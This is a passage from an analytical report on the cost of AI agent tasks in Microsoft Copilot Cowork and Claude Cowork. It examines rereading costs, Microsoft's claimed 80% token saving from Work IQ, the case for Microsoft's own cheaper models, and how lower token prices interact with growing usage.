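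The direct price estimate of $35,000 a year is also too low for an agent, because it allows roughly enough input tokens to read the material once, and an agent rereads it. In the 20-step example, reading everything once and writing the same output would cost about $1.08. Rereading raises that to $1.84 with ideal caching and $7.25 with none. Applying those ratios to the $35,000 gives roughly $59,000 to $233,000 a year. Good caching should keep the true figure well towards the lower end, so the price gap is probably still large, but smaller than eightfold.

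Rereading also helps explain why the two results differ. If a medium prompt costs $5 in Copilot Cowork and that is 35% less than in Claude Cowork, the Claude run costs about $7.70. Redress Compliance estimates 50 cents for the same kind of task. Most of that difference must come from how much work the agent does, since both figures are based on Anthropic's public prices.

Redress Compliance earns money by advising companies on their negotiations with Microsoft, so it benefits from a large gap, just as Microsoft benefits from a saving. Microsoft's test is more relevant to a company choosing between two finished agents. The company would learn more than it could from either comparison by running both products on its own typical tasks and recording which results people could use.

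### The claim that Work IQ saves 80%

Microsoft also says it saves tokens by giving the model less to read. Its licensing guidance states that Work IQ reduces the tokens needed for context retrieval and tool use "by up to 80%". That figure is a best case, and Microsoft doesn't say what it compared Work IQ with or how it measured the saving.

The figure is plausible for tool results. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, summarising large results also cut their average length by 80%. But shorter results can raise the bill if the agent goes back for the missing information, as in the experiment described earlier.

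A full 80% reduction in tool results would lower the cost of the 20-step example on Opus 5 by only 36%, from $1.84 to $1.18, because the model still has to read its instructions and write its output. The real saving would be smaller, because Microsoft gets this reduction by moving work into Work IQ, and it charges for that work too.

This claim is no reason for Cowork customers to lower their estimates. It appears in the part of the guidance about the Work IQ API, which is for other agents. Cowork has used Work IQ from the beginning, so its prices already reflect any savings from it.

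### Suleyman's case for Microsoft's own models

At Ignite, Mustafa Suleyman offered Microsoft's cheaper models as the answer to rising token bills. Shelton quotes him as saying that "the math just isn't sustainable" at the prices of the most advanced models. Suleyman runs the division that builds the cheaper models, so he was also promoting his own product.

His best example is in Excel. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* reports that, judging by user feedback, Microsoft's model is as good as GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks. Microsoft's model can run on older Nvidia A100 chips as well as the newer H100, so the company doesn't need its latest hardware to serve it.

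However, user feedback is a weak test for spreadsheets because people may not notice a wrong formula, just as the agents in *DocOps* often didn't. The result still supports using a small model for common, simple requests, which Microsoft intended Cowork 1 to handle.

Microsoft keeps the saving in Excel, since customers pay the same licence fee whichever model Microsoft uses. A cheaper model in Cowork could lower customers' bills directly, but by early December Microsoft had not announced the release of Cowork 1 or any other model of its own there.

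### Lower prices and higher use

Shelton objects that cheaper tokens don't limit how many tokens people use. If the price of a task falls by a share p, the bill stays the same when use grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p). So 25% more tasks cancel out a 20% cut, and 54% more cancel out a 35% cut. In the earlier illustrative month, a 35% cut would lower the usage charge from $115 to $75, and going from 30 tasks to 46 of the same mix would bring it back to $115.

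Use has been growing faster than that. Satya Nadella said in October that automated tasks across Copilot had nearly doubled since July. If Cowork tasks doubled and each became 20% cheaper, total spending would still rise by 60%. Microsoft said in November that nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 were using Cowork, up from more than half at launch.

This growth doesn't show that lower prices increased use of Cowork, because new users, new features and Microsoft's own encouragement would have increased it anyway. Copilot now suggests moving a request from Chat to Cowork when the request needs more than an answer. In the Frontier programme, Cowork also reads signals from emails and meetings and proposes the next task to hand over. The employee has to accept these suggestions, but each one accepted can lead to usage charges.

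Cheaper tasks should therefore lower the bill for a fixed amount of work, such as a weekly report, but the total bill will probably keep rising, as Gartner's forecast also implies. A price cut can increase both the bill and the benefit, because it makes more tasks worth running. For example, a task that saves $3 worth of an employee's time is worth running at $2 but not at $5.

Someone who already reaches the 4,000-credit spending limit every month will get more work done when tasks become cheaper, but the company will still pay $40.
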